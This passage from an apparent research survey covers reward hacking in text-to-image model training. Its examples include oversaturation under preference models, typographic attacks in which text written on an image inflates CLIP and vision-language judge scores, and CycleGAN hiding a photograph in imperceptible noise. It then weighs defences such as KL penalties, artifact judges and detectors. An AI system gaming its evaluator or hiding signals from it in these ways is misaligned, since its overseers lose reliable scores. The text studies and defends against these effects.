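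Adding CLIP to the score made faces from both GRPO methods at least as varied as the untrained model's, but Flow-GRPO's tonal variety recovered only to 0.316. CLIP gives a lower score to a picture that doesn't match its prompt, and a person's age or features may affect that score more than whether the picture is as dim as requested.

D²-Align began with a small experiment on HPS. A prompt that asked for minimalism had produced an oily, over-rendered picture with a high HPS score. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered that picture's score. So HPS does contain information about gloss, but with an ordinary prompt it affects the score too little. Chen and colleagues replaced the added word with a learned shift in the prompt's numerical representation, chosen to raise the scores of pictures from the untrained generator. They then trained the generator on the corrected score. It kept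 about two-thirds of DanceGRPO's gain in HPS and lost no tonal variety, so HPS scores can rise without a collapse in variety.

### Does access to gradients make exploits worse?

Hong and colleagues relayed a suspicion that direct gradients make a reward model easier to exploit. This is plausible, since gradient ascent on pixels very quickly finds noise that scores highly, and ReFL and DRaFT use the same kind of gradient. A fair test would train the same generator on the same reward model with and without direct gradients, then compare the images once their scores were equal.

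The comparison by Chen and colleagues falls short of that. SRPO and D²-Align pass gradients through the judge, and their pictures stayed more varied than those of the two policy-gradient methods, but they trained for 20 steps instead of 300. SRPO ended with a lower HPS score than the untrained model, so it had not yet exploited anything that HPS measures. D²-Align raised the score, but it did so by training on a corrected version of the judge.

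Policy gradients can produce ugly images even without the judge's gradient. When Black and colleagues rewarded large JPEG files, DDPO added high-frequency noise and sharp edges. When He and colleagues rewarded a generator using a program that reads the text in a picture, the generator made noisy images with blurred backgrounds. Ba and colleagues did use judge gradients, with CLIP, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, and only the CLIP run collapsed.

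Noise alone doesn't prove an exploit either. *PRDP* uses only the judge's scores, and without a limit on the size of each update, training became unstable and its pictures quickly turned into meaningless noise. The evidence does support a difference in speed. Chen and colleagues report that the GRPO methods needed more than 250 steps to approach what D²-Align reached in at most 20. Someone training with gradients may therefore have less time to notice a problem, but no experiment described here shows that the pictures are worse at the same score.

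### Small score gaps made large

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the exploitation to how GRPO computes advantages. The formula divides by the standard deviation of the scores, σ, so the size of the training update grows in proportion to 1/σ. Suppose a judge gives four pictures for the same prompt scores of 0.310, 0.311, 0.312 and 0.313. The standard deviation is about 0.0011, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the pictures are nearly identical, the update mostly follows the judge's errors. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage.

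Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, uses a second model to compare every pair of pictures in a group, and each picture's score is its share of wins. The resulting pictures satisfied 69.5% of the points in test prompts, compared with 63.6% when training on UnifiedReward directly, and were neither oversaturated nor unnaturally dark.

Pref-GRPO's explanation is less convincing than its result, because the method still divides by the standard deviation. With eight pictures per prompt and consistent comparisons, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, so the best picture always gets an advantage of 1.53, even if all eight are nearly identical. Pairwise comparison therefore magnifies trivial differences too. The improvement may come from the new judge, which reasons in text before it chooses, or from ignoring the size of the score gaps.

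He and colleagues tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation more directly, by leaving that step out. In their text-reading experiment, ordinary GRPO lowered the pictures' average HPSv3 score from 9.70 to 8.11. Without the division, the score fell to 8.32, and the drop in ImageReward score was about a third smaller. The division thus seems to make exploitation somewhat worse without being its main cause, at least when the reward comes from a text reader. Preference models may give more tightly clustered scores, which would make the effect larger.

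### Richer pictures that score lower

Reward models can also give too low a score to something people like. Ba and colleagues had a language model rewrite 360,000 user-written image prompts with more detail, then generated pictures from the refined prompts. They scored pictures against the original, simple prompts.

| Judge | Pictures from simple prompts | Pictures from refined prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
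| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 |
| BLIP's matching score | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.555 | 6.780 |

They explain the fall with an approximation from information theory. If I(v;t) is the information that picture v and text t share, then

CLIP score ≈ I(v;t) / √( I(t) · I(v) ).

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and the picture includes all of them. If the picture contains 9 units, the score is 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67. If extra background detail raises that to 16, the score falls to 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.5, although the picture still shows everything the prompt asked for. The formula is an analogy, since CLIP does not compute these quantities, but it describes the results well for CLIP and BLIP, whose training rewards a close match in both directions.

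The evidence against preference models is weaker. HPSv2 and PickScore barely changed, and in direct comparisons PickScore ranked the refined picture above the one people had preferred from the original prompt 75% of the time. Ba and colleagues count the other 25% as errors because their ranking always puts refined pictures first, but some viewers who asked for "a cat" surely prefer the plainer picture.

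Their new judges match this ranking 100% of the time, which mainly shows that they learned the rule. Better evidence comes from a comparison on 300 prompts, in which ten annotators preferred pictures from a generator trained on one of the new judges to those from the original generator 70.9% of the time. That judge takes only the image as input. But a judge trained to rank the more elaborate picture first could also lead generators to exaggerate detail.

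### What the KL penalty costs

The usual defence is the KL penalty, weighted by a number β:

objective = average score − β · KL(trained generator ‖ original generator).

A larger β keeps the generator closer to the original. The optimal generator multiplies each picture's original probability by exp(J/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the original generator makes a natural picture and a garish one equally often, and the judge scores the garish one a point higher. With β = 1, the trained generator makes the garish picture 2.7 times as often as the natural one. With β = 0.2, it makes the garish picture 148 times as often. The penalty limits how far an error in the judge's ranking can shift the generator, but it does not correct the error.

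*PRDP* shows the effect on the LAION predictor, with PickScore and HPSv2 held out.

| Model | Aesthetic score (used in training) | PickScore | HPSv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 5.49 | 0.2155 | 0.2836 |
| DDPO, no penalty | 9.52 | 0.1989 | 0.2629 |
| PRDP, β = 0.1 | 9.70 | 0.2038 | 0.2647 |
| PRDP, β = 1 | 8.62 | 0.2199 | 0.2794 |
| PRDP, β = 10 | 7.45 | 0.2212 | 0.2841 |

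With the strongest penalty, the gain in aesthetic score was less than half the largest gain, but this was the only penalty at which neither held-out judge's score fell below its starting value. If the last two points of aesthetic score came from exploiting the metric, the images were no worse without them. These values of β are not comparable with other methods' because PRDP's code averages over the denoising steps.

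He and colleagues measured how much the penalty reduced gains on tasks where a higher score is more likely to reflect real ability. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on GenEval for 2,000 steps. Without a penalty, and without dividing by the standard deviation, the GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, while HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.91. With β = 0.01, GenEval reached only 0.81, a gain about two-fifths smaller, but HPSv3 rose to 10.17 and variety stayed almost unchanged.

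Another experiment suggests that some of the lost gain did not reflect general skill. He and colleagues trained the generator to draw one to nine objects, then tested it on ten or eleven.

| Training | Accuracy in training | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
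| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

A penalty of 0.01 lowered the score on the numbers used in training by 21 points but barely lowered the score on new numbers. A penalty of 0.04 limited both scores.

GARDO tries to avoid this drawback by applying the KL penalty only to suspicious pictures. It ranks each batch by the training score, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, and penalises the roughly 10% of pictures that rank much higher on the training score than on the other two. The penalty normally limits how far the model can move from the original generator, so GARDO occasionally replaces that reference with a recent copy of the model to allow further progress. It also gives more credit to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group.

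On GenEval, GARDO matched the 0.95 that ordinary GRPO scored without a penalty. Its HPSv3 score of 9.27 was far better than the unpenalised run's 6.73, but still below the scores of the untrained model and the run with an ordinary penalty. Its good results on ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor are weaker evidence, since GARDO used both to help choose which pictures to penalise. Neither of GARDO's main training scores was a preference model, and the method may work less well on one, because GARDO would not flag pictures that exploit a bias the preference model shares with both ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor.

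### How saturated is too saturated?

The clearest cases are those in which the image contradicts the prompt. If someone asks for a tiger in muted colours and gets a glowing orange one, the picture is too saturated, however attractive it is. DivGenBench's tonal prompts test for this kind of error. After long training, DDPO ignored the animal in the prompt, which is also an error regardless of taste.

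Most prompts do not mention colour, and for these, whether training went too far depends on who is judging. In PRDP's experiment, at an aesthetic score of 8.62, the held-out PickScore was still above its starting value, but HPSv2, also held out, had fallen below its own. The drawings that Black and colleagues obtained are similarly ambiguous, because LAION's raters gave high marks to artwork and some of them might well have preferred a drawing of a cat to a photograph.

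People disagree about colour more than about other qualities. In a second survey by Chen and colleagues, evaluators chose the best of five pictures, each from a different model, for each of 100 prompts. D²-Align won 61.7% of the votes for detail. It also came first for natural and harmonious colour, but with only 29.0%. No single level of saturation would have satisfied most of those evaluators.

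Viewers can also disagree about one quality of a picture while another improves. The dark pictures that Wang and colleagues got from UnifiedReward followed more of the points in their prompts than the original generator's pictures did, so a viewer who likes dark pictures would see only an improvement. But differences in taste do not excuse a collapse into one style, because a generator that makes every picture dark or every picture vivid suits one group of viewers and fails the others, including those who ask for something else.

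For prompts that don't specify colours, researchers could show people, ideally the original raters, pictures made from the same prompt and starting noise at successive stages of training. They could then find the stage at which most people begin to choose the earlier picture. The surveys by Chen and colleagues and by Ba and colleagues recruited new evaluators and compared finished models, so they show which model people prefer but not when in training the pictures became too exaggerated.

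## Written words and hidden signals that raise the score

The fourth pattern, a signal to the judge, raises the score by giving the judge information without depicting what the prompt asked for. An oversaturated picture of a tiger, by contrast, still depicts a tiger. Most recorded cases of this pattern involve written words. In a related case, a network hid a whole photograph in noise too faint to see.

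### Labels that fool CLIP

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP at OpenAI, noticed that the model was learning to read text in images and suggested testing whether words could fool it. Goh, Olah and colleagues call this kind of trick a typographic attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They put false handwritten labels on everyday objects, which often changed how a classifier built on CLIP's features identified them. To measure the effect, they printed a word in eight fixed places on ImageNet photographs. The classifier's top guess for one photograph was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. After "pizza" was added, it gave pizza 83.7% and Chihuahua 1.5%.

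They tested each of the following words on 1,000 photographs and counted a success only if the intended class became the classifier's first choice.

| Text added | Intended class | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

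Without added text, the classifier was right on 74.2% of the photographs. Goh and colleagues found these words by looking for neurons that respond to particular text and by trying short class names, so a word picked at random would probably work less often.

Many neurons in CLIP's image network respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, to drawings of him and to the written word "spider". Another, according to OpenAI, responds both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. In simplified form, CLIP's score for an image and a text is

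score = (sum over neurons of xᵢ · wᵢ) / (‖x‖ · ‖t‖),

where xᵢ is the activation of neuron i, t is the list of numbers for the text, and wᵢ is the weight that the text gives to that neuron. The text "a piggy bank" gives the piggy-bank neuron a large positive weight. Dollar signs activate that neuron, so they raise the score much as a drawing of a piggy bank would.

CLIP probably learned to read because its training images came with captions. The sign in a photograph of a bakery often repeats a word from the caption, so a network that reads the sign can match the photograph to its caption more easily. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *SCAM* that the training data matter. They collected 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and had 99 CLIP-type models choose between the object's name and that word. For comparison,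 they covered the writing with the note's colour.

The writing lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. One network design identified the object correctly 40% of the time when trained by OpenAI and 75% of the time when trained on CommonPool, a public dataset. With the writing covered, both versions were right about 99% of the time.

### Players who wrote out the prompt

A typographic attack needs no access to a network's gradients, so people can find one by trial and error. This happened in paint.wtf, an online game that the computer-vision company Roboflow built with a partner (Roboflow, 2021). The game showed players an absurd prompt, such as a giraffe in the Arctic, and CLIP ranked their drawings by similarity to it. Players submitted more than 100,000 drawings in the first week. They found they could just write the prompt on the canvas and still rank fairly high.

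In *120k players in a week*, Nelson (2023), a co-founder of Roboflow, gives an example from a prompt with 10,187 entries. One player's drawing of a raccoon driving a tractor ranked 586th. Another player wrote only the words "a raccoon driving a tractor" and ranked 81st, in the top 1%. Nelson does not report how many players wrote words instead of drawing, but the two ranks show that written words could beat a real drawing.

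Roboflow used CLIP itself to detect players who wrote the prompt in their drawings. If a drawing matched "An image that contains handwriting" better than it matched the prompt, the game lowered its score. Searches guided by CLIP can also write the prompt into an image without a human player, as Fort and Whitaker's program did.

### A generator that wrote the number

Black and colleagues came across a typographic attack while training Stable Diffusion on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. They scored the pictures with the vision-language model LLaVA. The generator learned to write text that loosely resembled the requested number instead of drawing that many animals. In the published example, "sixx ttutttas" appears above eight turtles.

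The score measured how much of the prompt had a counterpart in LLaVA's description of the picture, so extra details in the description did little to lower it. If the text led LLaVA to mention six turtles, the description matched the prompt whatever the picture showed.

Without being told to write, the generator must sometimes have produced letter-like shapes by chance, and training then reinforced those that raised the score. Black and colleagues do not report how often the generator wrote numbers or how the scores changed with the text removed. Their explanation is still plausible, because later tests found LLaVA models unusually sensitive to writing in images.

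Unwanted text also appeared in images from a much newer generator. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev using a preference model that had learned from about 5 million human votes. They added checklists for requested content and, where the prompt required strict adherence, for unrequested additions. Garbled or unrequested text was one of two recurring problems in the 205 failures they examined from the trained generator. In one picture, unrequested text covered a napkin.

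It is less clear that this text was a signal to the judge. "Sixx ttutttas" is close enough to "six turtles" to carry a message, but a meaningless string on a napkin may carry none. The preference model may have learned that people like pictures with signs and lettering, in which case the text exaggerates a feature people like. Or the model may have a blind spot and fail to penalise garbled letters. Scoring the same picture without the text, and again with different gibberish, would help distinguish these explanations.

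### How much text sways vision-language judges

False labels mislead some vision-language models much more than others. When Westerhoff and colleagues asked such models to choose between the object and the written word, GPT-4o lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 8. Three LLaVA models that share one CLIP image network did worse. The two smaller ones were right 58% of the time and the largest 85%, so a larger language model seems to partly compensate for the image network's weakness.

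Grading a picture is a different task from naming an object. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, asked vision-language models to score how well 500 generated pictures matched their prompts. They had altered many of the prompts before generating the pictures, so that the matches ranged from poor to good. They then wrote the original prompt on each picture and asked for a new score. In other versions they wrote only "Reference Image" or added a black border. These are the average scores for five of the judges:

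| Judge | Original | Prompt written on it | "Reference Image" written on it | Black border |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.81 | 1.91 | 1.82 | 1.89 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.63 | 1.71 | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | 1.28 | 1.53 | 1.24 | 1.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.55 | 2.76 | 2.55 | 2.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.34 | 2.16 | 1.61 | 1.47 |

Writing the prompt on the picture raised every judge's average score. For GPT-4o, Qwen and LLaVA, it raised the score much more than a border or irrelevant words did, so the content of the text mattered. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4.1, where a plain border had almost as large an effect, and for GPT-4.1-mini, where the border had a larger one. The scores from these two models may have risen mostly because the picture had changed.

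A model that resists false labels can still give unreliable scores. GPT-4o rarely mistook an object for the word beside it, but writing the prompt on a picture raised the average score it gave by 19%.

Hwang and colleagues also told GPT-4.1-mini to ignore changes that did not affect how well the picture matched the prompt. The score increase from the written prompt fell only from 5.8% to 5.3%. But that judge reacted more to borders than to text, so the result does not show whether a warning would help a judge that reacts mainly to text. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the effect may be larger or smaller in the judges of late 2026.

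### When the prompt asks for words

Suppose a prompt asks for a concert poster titled "Jazz on the Lake". Adding the title raises the judge's score J. It also raises the target H, because people prefer the poster with the title the prompt asks for, so the title is not an exploit. If the prompt asks only for a lake at dusk, writing "lake" across the sky might still raise J, but most people would consider it a flaw.

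One test is to cover the writing and score the picture again, much as Westerhoff and colleagues covered their sticky notes. If J falls while people like the picture at least as much as before, the writing was raising the score without making the picture more appealing to people.

The test fails when the requested words also help to hide a mistake. For example, a poster meant to show six turtles under the title "Six Turtles" might show eight. Covering the title would lower both J and H, since the title belongs there. A better test would keep the title and compare this poster with one that shows six turtles. If the judge scores them equally, it is not penalising the wrong count. Covering the title on both posters would then show whether the words are the reason.

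Roboflow found that its game's penalty for handwriting needed careful tuning, because some good drawings, such as one of a "most fabulous monster" on the cover of *Vogue*, contained harmless text. In a second post, Roboflow (2021) reports that the drawing with the highest similarity to its prompt, at 0.460, showed a Utah hunting licence. The game penalised it for using text, although a real hunting licence is covered in text. The highest-scoring drawing without text, an elephant on top of a house, scored 0.441.

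Ban and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having a language model read each prompt and decide whether unrequested text would be a fault. Only then does their text detector apply. The detector cancels credit that the preference model would otherwise have given:

corrected score = z − v · max(z, 0),

where z is the preference score relative to the batch average, and v is 1 if the detector finds a violation and 0 otherwise. A picture with a score of 1.5 and garbled text gets 0, while one with a score of −0.5 keeps it. Avoiding text earns nothing extra, so the generator gains nothing by learning to please the detector.

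When Ban and colleagues replaced the veto with a bonus for passing the detectors, a Gemini model preferred the trained generator's pictures to the original's 52.6% of the time, down from 63.5%. Applying the detectors to every prompt, rather than only to relevant ones, gave 55.9%. But with PickScore as the preference model, this restriction to relevant prompts made almost no difference. These comparisons also included a detector for excessive photorealism, so they do not isolate the effect of checking for text.

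The detectors did not raise the overall win rate, which was 64.2% without them, but they increased the share of wins due to clean text from 3% to 9%.

### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned a photograph into a map, and another, G, turned a map into a photograph. Discriminators rewarded realistic outputs, and a further loss rewarded both networks for recovering the original image after a round trip:

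loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

where x is a photograph and y a map. The intention was that F would preserve the photograph's content in the visible features of the map.

However, photographs with different roof colours or trees can correspond to the same map, so G should not be able to recover those details. Yet G reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof from a part of the map that looked solid grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained signal across areas that had looked empty.

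They tested this signal by adding random noise to the map before G converted it back. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Noise that varied little between neighbouring pixels had much less effect. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Most of the information was therefore in tiny differences between neighbouring pixels, not in the visible map.

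Chu and colleagues could also use gradient descent to alter almost any map imperceptibly so that G produced a photograph of their choice. This is an adversarial attack on G, and they argue that CycleGAN's training amounts to a continual attack of the same kind, in which F learns to make the altered maps. The changes needed became smaller as training went on, which suggests that training also made G easier to attack.

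The reconstruction loss was a fixed formula that compared pixels rather than a learned metric, and its low value correctly reflected that the photograph had been recovered. The case still resembles the fourth pattern because the loss depended on a trained network, G, and F lowered it by adding information that G could use but that depicted nothing on the map. The main difference is that F and G trained together, whereas LLaVA stayed fixed while Stable Diffusion learned to write numbers that raised LLaVA's score.

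Hidden signals are harder for people to notice than written words, but easier to destroy. The random shifts and noise that help keep CLIP-guided searches from producing adversarial images would probably disrupt a signal as fragile as CycleGAN's. They would affect writing less. In Westerhoff and colleagues' study, nine people wrote and photographed sticky notes, which misled models despite the differences in handwriting and lighting.

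## Defects that judges miss, and whether a second judge helps

If a judge does not detect extra fingers, training on its scores does nothing to remove them. They can also become more common as a side effect of changes that raise the score, such as added detail.

### Four training runs with the same defects

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro in four runs, each with a different judge. The first was HPS. The second was Grounding DINO, an object detector, which checked for the objects named in the prompt. The third was a vision-language model fine-tuned to check whether a picture matches its prompt, and the fourth combined HPS with the detector.

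Each run improved on the measure it was trained on. The runs trained on the detector or on prompt matching produced simpler scenes and scored worse on HPS, on an aesthetic predictor and on DeQA, which rates image quality. Training on HPS and the detector together gave steadier gains but did not remove the oversaturated colours that HPS encouraged.

All four runs produced distorted or duplicated objects, including misshapen tennis rackets, people with extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out whether judges penalise such defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. In each pair, both pictures had the same prompt, but only one had visible defects. A judge got one point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

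| Judge | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Prompt-matching model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
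| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

On 202 pairs, random guessing would give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time. HPS and DeQA are within that range. MANIQA and the aesthetic predictor are slightly below it, so training on either might encourage defects. The detector was right 78% of the time when it preferred one picture, but it gave most pairs equal scores.

ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' own judge. It asks Qwen2.5-VL whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and its score is

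p("no") / ( p("no") + p("yes") ).

Hong and colleagues used a program to improve the wording of the question. It collected pictures that the judge got wrong with the current wording, used those mistakes to propose new wordings, and kept the best ones. The process used about 200 labelled pictures of the same general kind as the test pairs, which gave ArtifactReward an advantage over the other judges.

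They also measured realism with a benchmark called WISE, on a small and a large version of Janus-Pro.

| Judge used in training | Small model | Small, with ArtifactReward added | Large model | Large, with ArtifactReward added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| Prompt-matching model | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
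| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

The small model's realism score rose in all four runs that Hong and colleagues describe as reward hacking. GPT-4o judges this benchmark and may miss deformed objects, as the other judges do. But the small model was a weak generator, and training may have improved its pictures in other ways. ArtifactReward's score did not rise meaningfully in any of the four runs, which suggests that training failed to remove the defects, but this is weaker evidence than a count showing that defects became more common.

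The large model trained on HPS is a clearer case of exploitation, because its realism fell while its aesthetics score rose from 0.553 to 0.653. Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every run, but all three benchmarks in the study use models as judges, so it is unclear how much of the improvement people would notice.

### When judges fail together

Suppose each judge's score is the target plus an error that all the judges share, c, and an error of its own, eᵢ:

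Jᵢ = H + c + eᵢ.

Averaging many judges' scores makes their individual errors cancel but leaves the shared error c unchanged. The difference between two judges' scores is e₁ − e₂, which does not contain c. Suppose a six-fingered portrait deserves a 5, the shared error is 2, and the individual errors are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. The three judges then return 7.3, 6.9 and 6.8, which agree closely but are all about 2 points too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also argues that correlated judges add votes but little information, and that disagreement cannot reveal an error they all share.

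Judges can make the same errors partly because they share features. HPS, PickScore and the common aesthetic predictors all build on CLIP, and the feature-space comparisons for FID showed that networks trained on ImageNet classes can be misled in similar ways. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such errors transfer between models in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs to fool ten ImageNet classifiers at once, then tried them on two others. The attacks succeeded 57 to 89% of the time, although one of the two classifiers had been adversarially trained. The same alterations changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers when they were flipped upside down before being added to the photographs. An optimiser that has to satisfy ten similar judges is therefore likely to find errors that an eleventh shares.

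Two judges can also miss the same defect even when they use different features. HPS and the object detector work very differently, but neither reliably penalises a deformed racket. Suppose the detector's scores decided each pair and HPS only broke ties, with its usual accuracy. Together they would choose the clean picture about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for ArtifactReward alone.

A second judge therefore helps most if it penalises something the first ignores. Hong and colleagues also tested T2I-R1, an existing training method that already combined four judges. Adding ArtifactReward raised its realism score on the small model from 0.495 to 0.558. The same applies to held-out judges, so HPS would be a poor check for extra limbs even if nobody had trained on it.

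### Smoothing the judge's score

Another remedy is to make a single judge harder to exploit. Adversarial training can do this for classifiers, but Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, consider it impractical for preference models because it would take too much labelled data. They leave the judge as it is and train the generator on the lowest score that a small change to the picture could produce:

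flattened score = min over ‖ε‖ < ρ of J(x + ε) ≈ J( x − ρ · g/‖g‖ ),

where g is the gradient of the score at picture x and ρ limits the size of the change. If the score drops steeply when the pixels change slightly, the picture loses most of its advantage. For small changes the drop is about ρ‖g‖, so the method favours pictures around which the score varies slowly. Kim and Sim also apply a small, score-lowering change to the generator's weights before computing each update.

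To test the idea, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured this drop, which they call sharpness, throughout training. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, neither of which they used in training. The measurements come from successive stages of one run, and any two quantities that drift steadily during training will be correlated, so the correlations are weak evidence that sharpness causes exploitation.

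The comparison of finished generators is more informative. AlignProp, like ReFL, trains on the judge's gradient. On prompts from the HPS test set, Kim and Sim report:

| Generator | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
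| ReFL, flattened | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

Plain AlignProp raised HPS and lowered PickScore, and flattening raised all three scores. But flattening raised HPS far more than plain AlignProp had, so better optimisation may account for much of the benefit. ReFL worked well without flattening and gained little from it. Kim and Sim also surveyed 17 people, which they acknowledge is too few for firm conclusions.

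Flattening is designed for scores that depend on tiny changes. A judge that does not penalize a sixth finger gives similar scores to the six-fingered hand and all slight variations of it, so the finger does not reduce the lowest score nearby. Kim and Sim report fewer malformed body parts in their example pictures but give no count. The held-out judges cannot show whether flattening reduces these defects either, since ImageReward scored the clean picture higher in only about two-thirds of Hong and colleagues' pairs.

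### Retraining the judge on its exploits

A judge can learn to penalise a defect if researchers add examples of it to the training data. Evolutionary artists did this for years before preference models existed, by adding each run's images to their critic's training set. In *On the development of evolutionary artificial artists*, Machado, Romero and colleagues (2007) report that the retrained critics always classified more than 98% of test images correctly, yet every time, evolution still found images that the critics classified as paintings. A judge that is accurate on ordinary examples can still be easy to exploit, because a search can concentrate on the few per cent that it gets wrong.

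Soderlund and Blair, in *Adversarial Image Generation using Evolution and Deep Learning*, tested how much history such a critic needs. In each of 500 rounds, they evolved one image to pass as a handwritten digit and then retrained the critic. Some critics trained on every earlier image, others only on those from the last ten rounds. After the runs, each final critic scored images from other runs, from 0 for real to 100 for artificial. These are the averages for critics that started from fresh weights every round:

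| Critic trained on | Images from runs with ten-round critics | Images from runs with all-round critics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last ten rounds | 45 | 2 |
| All rounds | 99 | 62 |

Critics with a short history accepted almost every image from the runs with longer histories. Critics trained on all rounds were much harder to fool, but gave an average score of only 62 to images evolved against other critics of the same kind. Soderlund and Blair noticed that the images scored as most convincing across all the final critics tended to look most like digits. Separately trained critics were therefore a useful held-out check here, even though they shared a design and a set of real digits.

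Blair's *Adversarial evolution and deep learning* used photographs of ten landmarks as the real images and retrained the critic on every earlier image for 600 to 1,000 rounds. Some of the images Blair selected still showed the surrounding landscape without the building. He explains that networks of this kind add up visual evidence, so an abundance of some features can make up for the absence of others.

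The discriminator in a GAN takes retraining further, because it keeps learning while the generator trains. For an image x, an ideal discriminator returns

D(x) = p_real(x) / ( p_real(x) + p_generated(x) ),

where the two terms are how often x occurs among real and generated images. If one in 10,000 photographs shows a dog with two heads but one in 100 generated pictures does, the score for such a picture is about 0.01. Any defect that becomes common in the generator's output therefore loses its value, provided that the discriminator can detect it. Real discriminators fall short of this ideal. The one in Projected FastGAN, built on ImageNet features, let through many distorted faces.

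Unlike a preference model, a discriminator gives higher scores to pictures that resemble its training images, even in their dull lighting and poor composition. An ordinary discriminator without access to the prompt cannot assess whether a picture shows what the user asked for. Its scores are also hard to use for measuring progress, because the same picture can get a different score after the next update.

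### Five million votes and a veto

Ban and colleagues trained their preference model on about five million votes from Arena, a site where people compare pictures from two unnamed generators. When they used this model alone to train FLUX.2-dev, a Gemini model chose the best resulting version over the original only 50.7% of the time, and the pictures left out more and more of what was in the prompts.

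Adding the checklist of requested content raised the win rate to 58.9%, and adding the checklist for unrequested content raised it to 64.2%. Collecting more votes had a smaller effect. With both checklists, the win rate was 53.7% for a preference model trained on 10,000 votes, 60.7% for 100,000 and 64.2% for the full set. Ban and colleagues used only one random seed, so small differences may be due to chance. They suggest that the votes contain little information about missing objects and other details specific to a prompt.

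Besides the detector for garbled or unrequested text, they added one for a drift towards photographs when the prompt asked for another style, such as a children's book illustration. Whether a picture is too photographic is hard to tell from that picture alone, so this detector compares it with one that the original generator made for the same prompt. Like the text detector, it can only cancel credit given by the preference model.

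The detectors did not raise the overall win rate, but averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without them raised it to 66.0%. The two generators clearly lost to the original on 204 and 234 of 1,000 prompts. Both did on 92 prompts, almost twice the roughly 48 expected if their failures had been independent. The separate training runs therefore had some weaknesses in common and some that differed.

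Held-out judges sometimes disagreed about these generators. When Ban and colleagues trained on a preference model alone, Gemini favoured the generator trained on Arena's model over the one trained on PickScore, with win rates of 50.7% to 46.1%. GPT-5.4 favoured the PickScore one, by 51.7% to 41.7%. A researcher using only one of these judges would not have seen that the ranking was in doubt.

Human votes gave clearer support to the full method. On Arena's public leaderboard, the final generator scored 69 points higher than the original, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Ban and colleagues work at Arena, and voters on the same site supplied both the training data and the final test. This is good evidence that Arena's voters prefer the new pictures, but any defect those voters tend to overlook could survive both training and testing.

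Detectors of this kind also lag behind the exploits, because someone has to look through failures, recognise a recurring defect and write a question about it. By then a generator has already learned to produce the defect.

### People as the final judge

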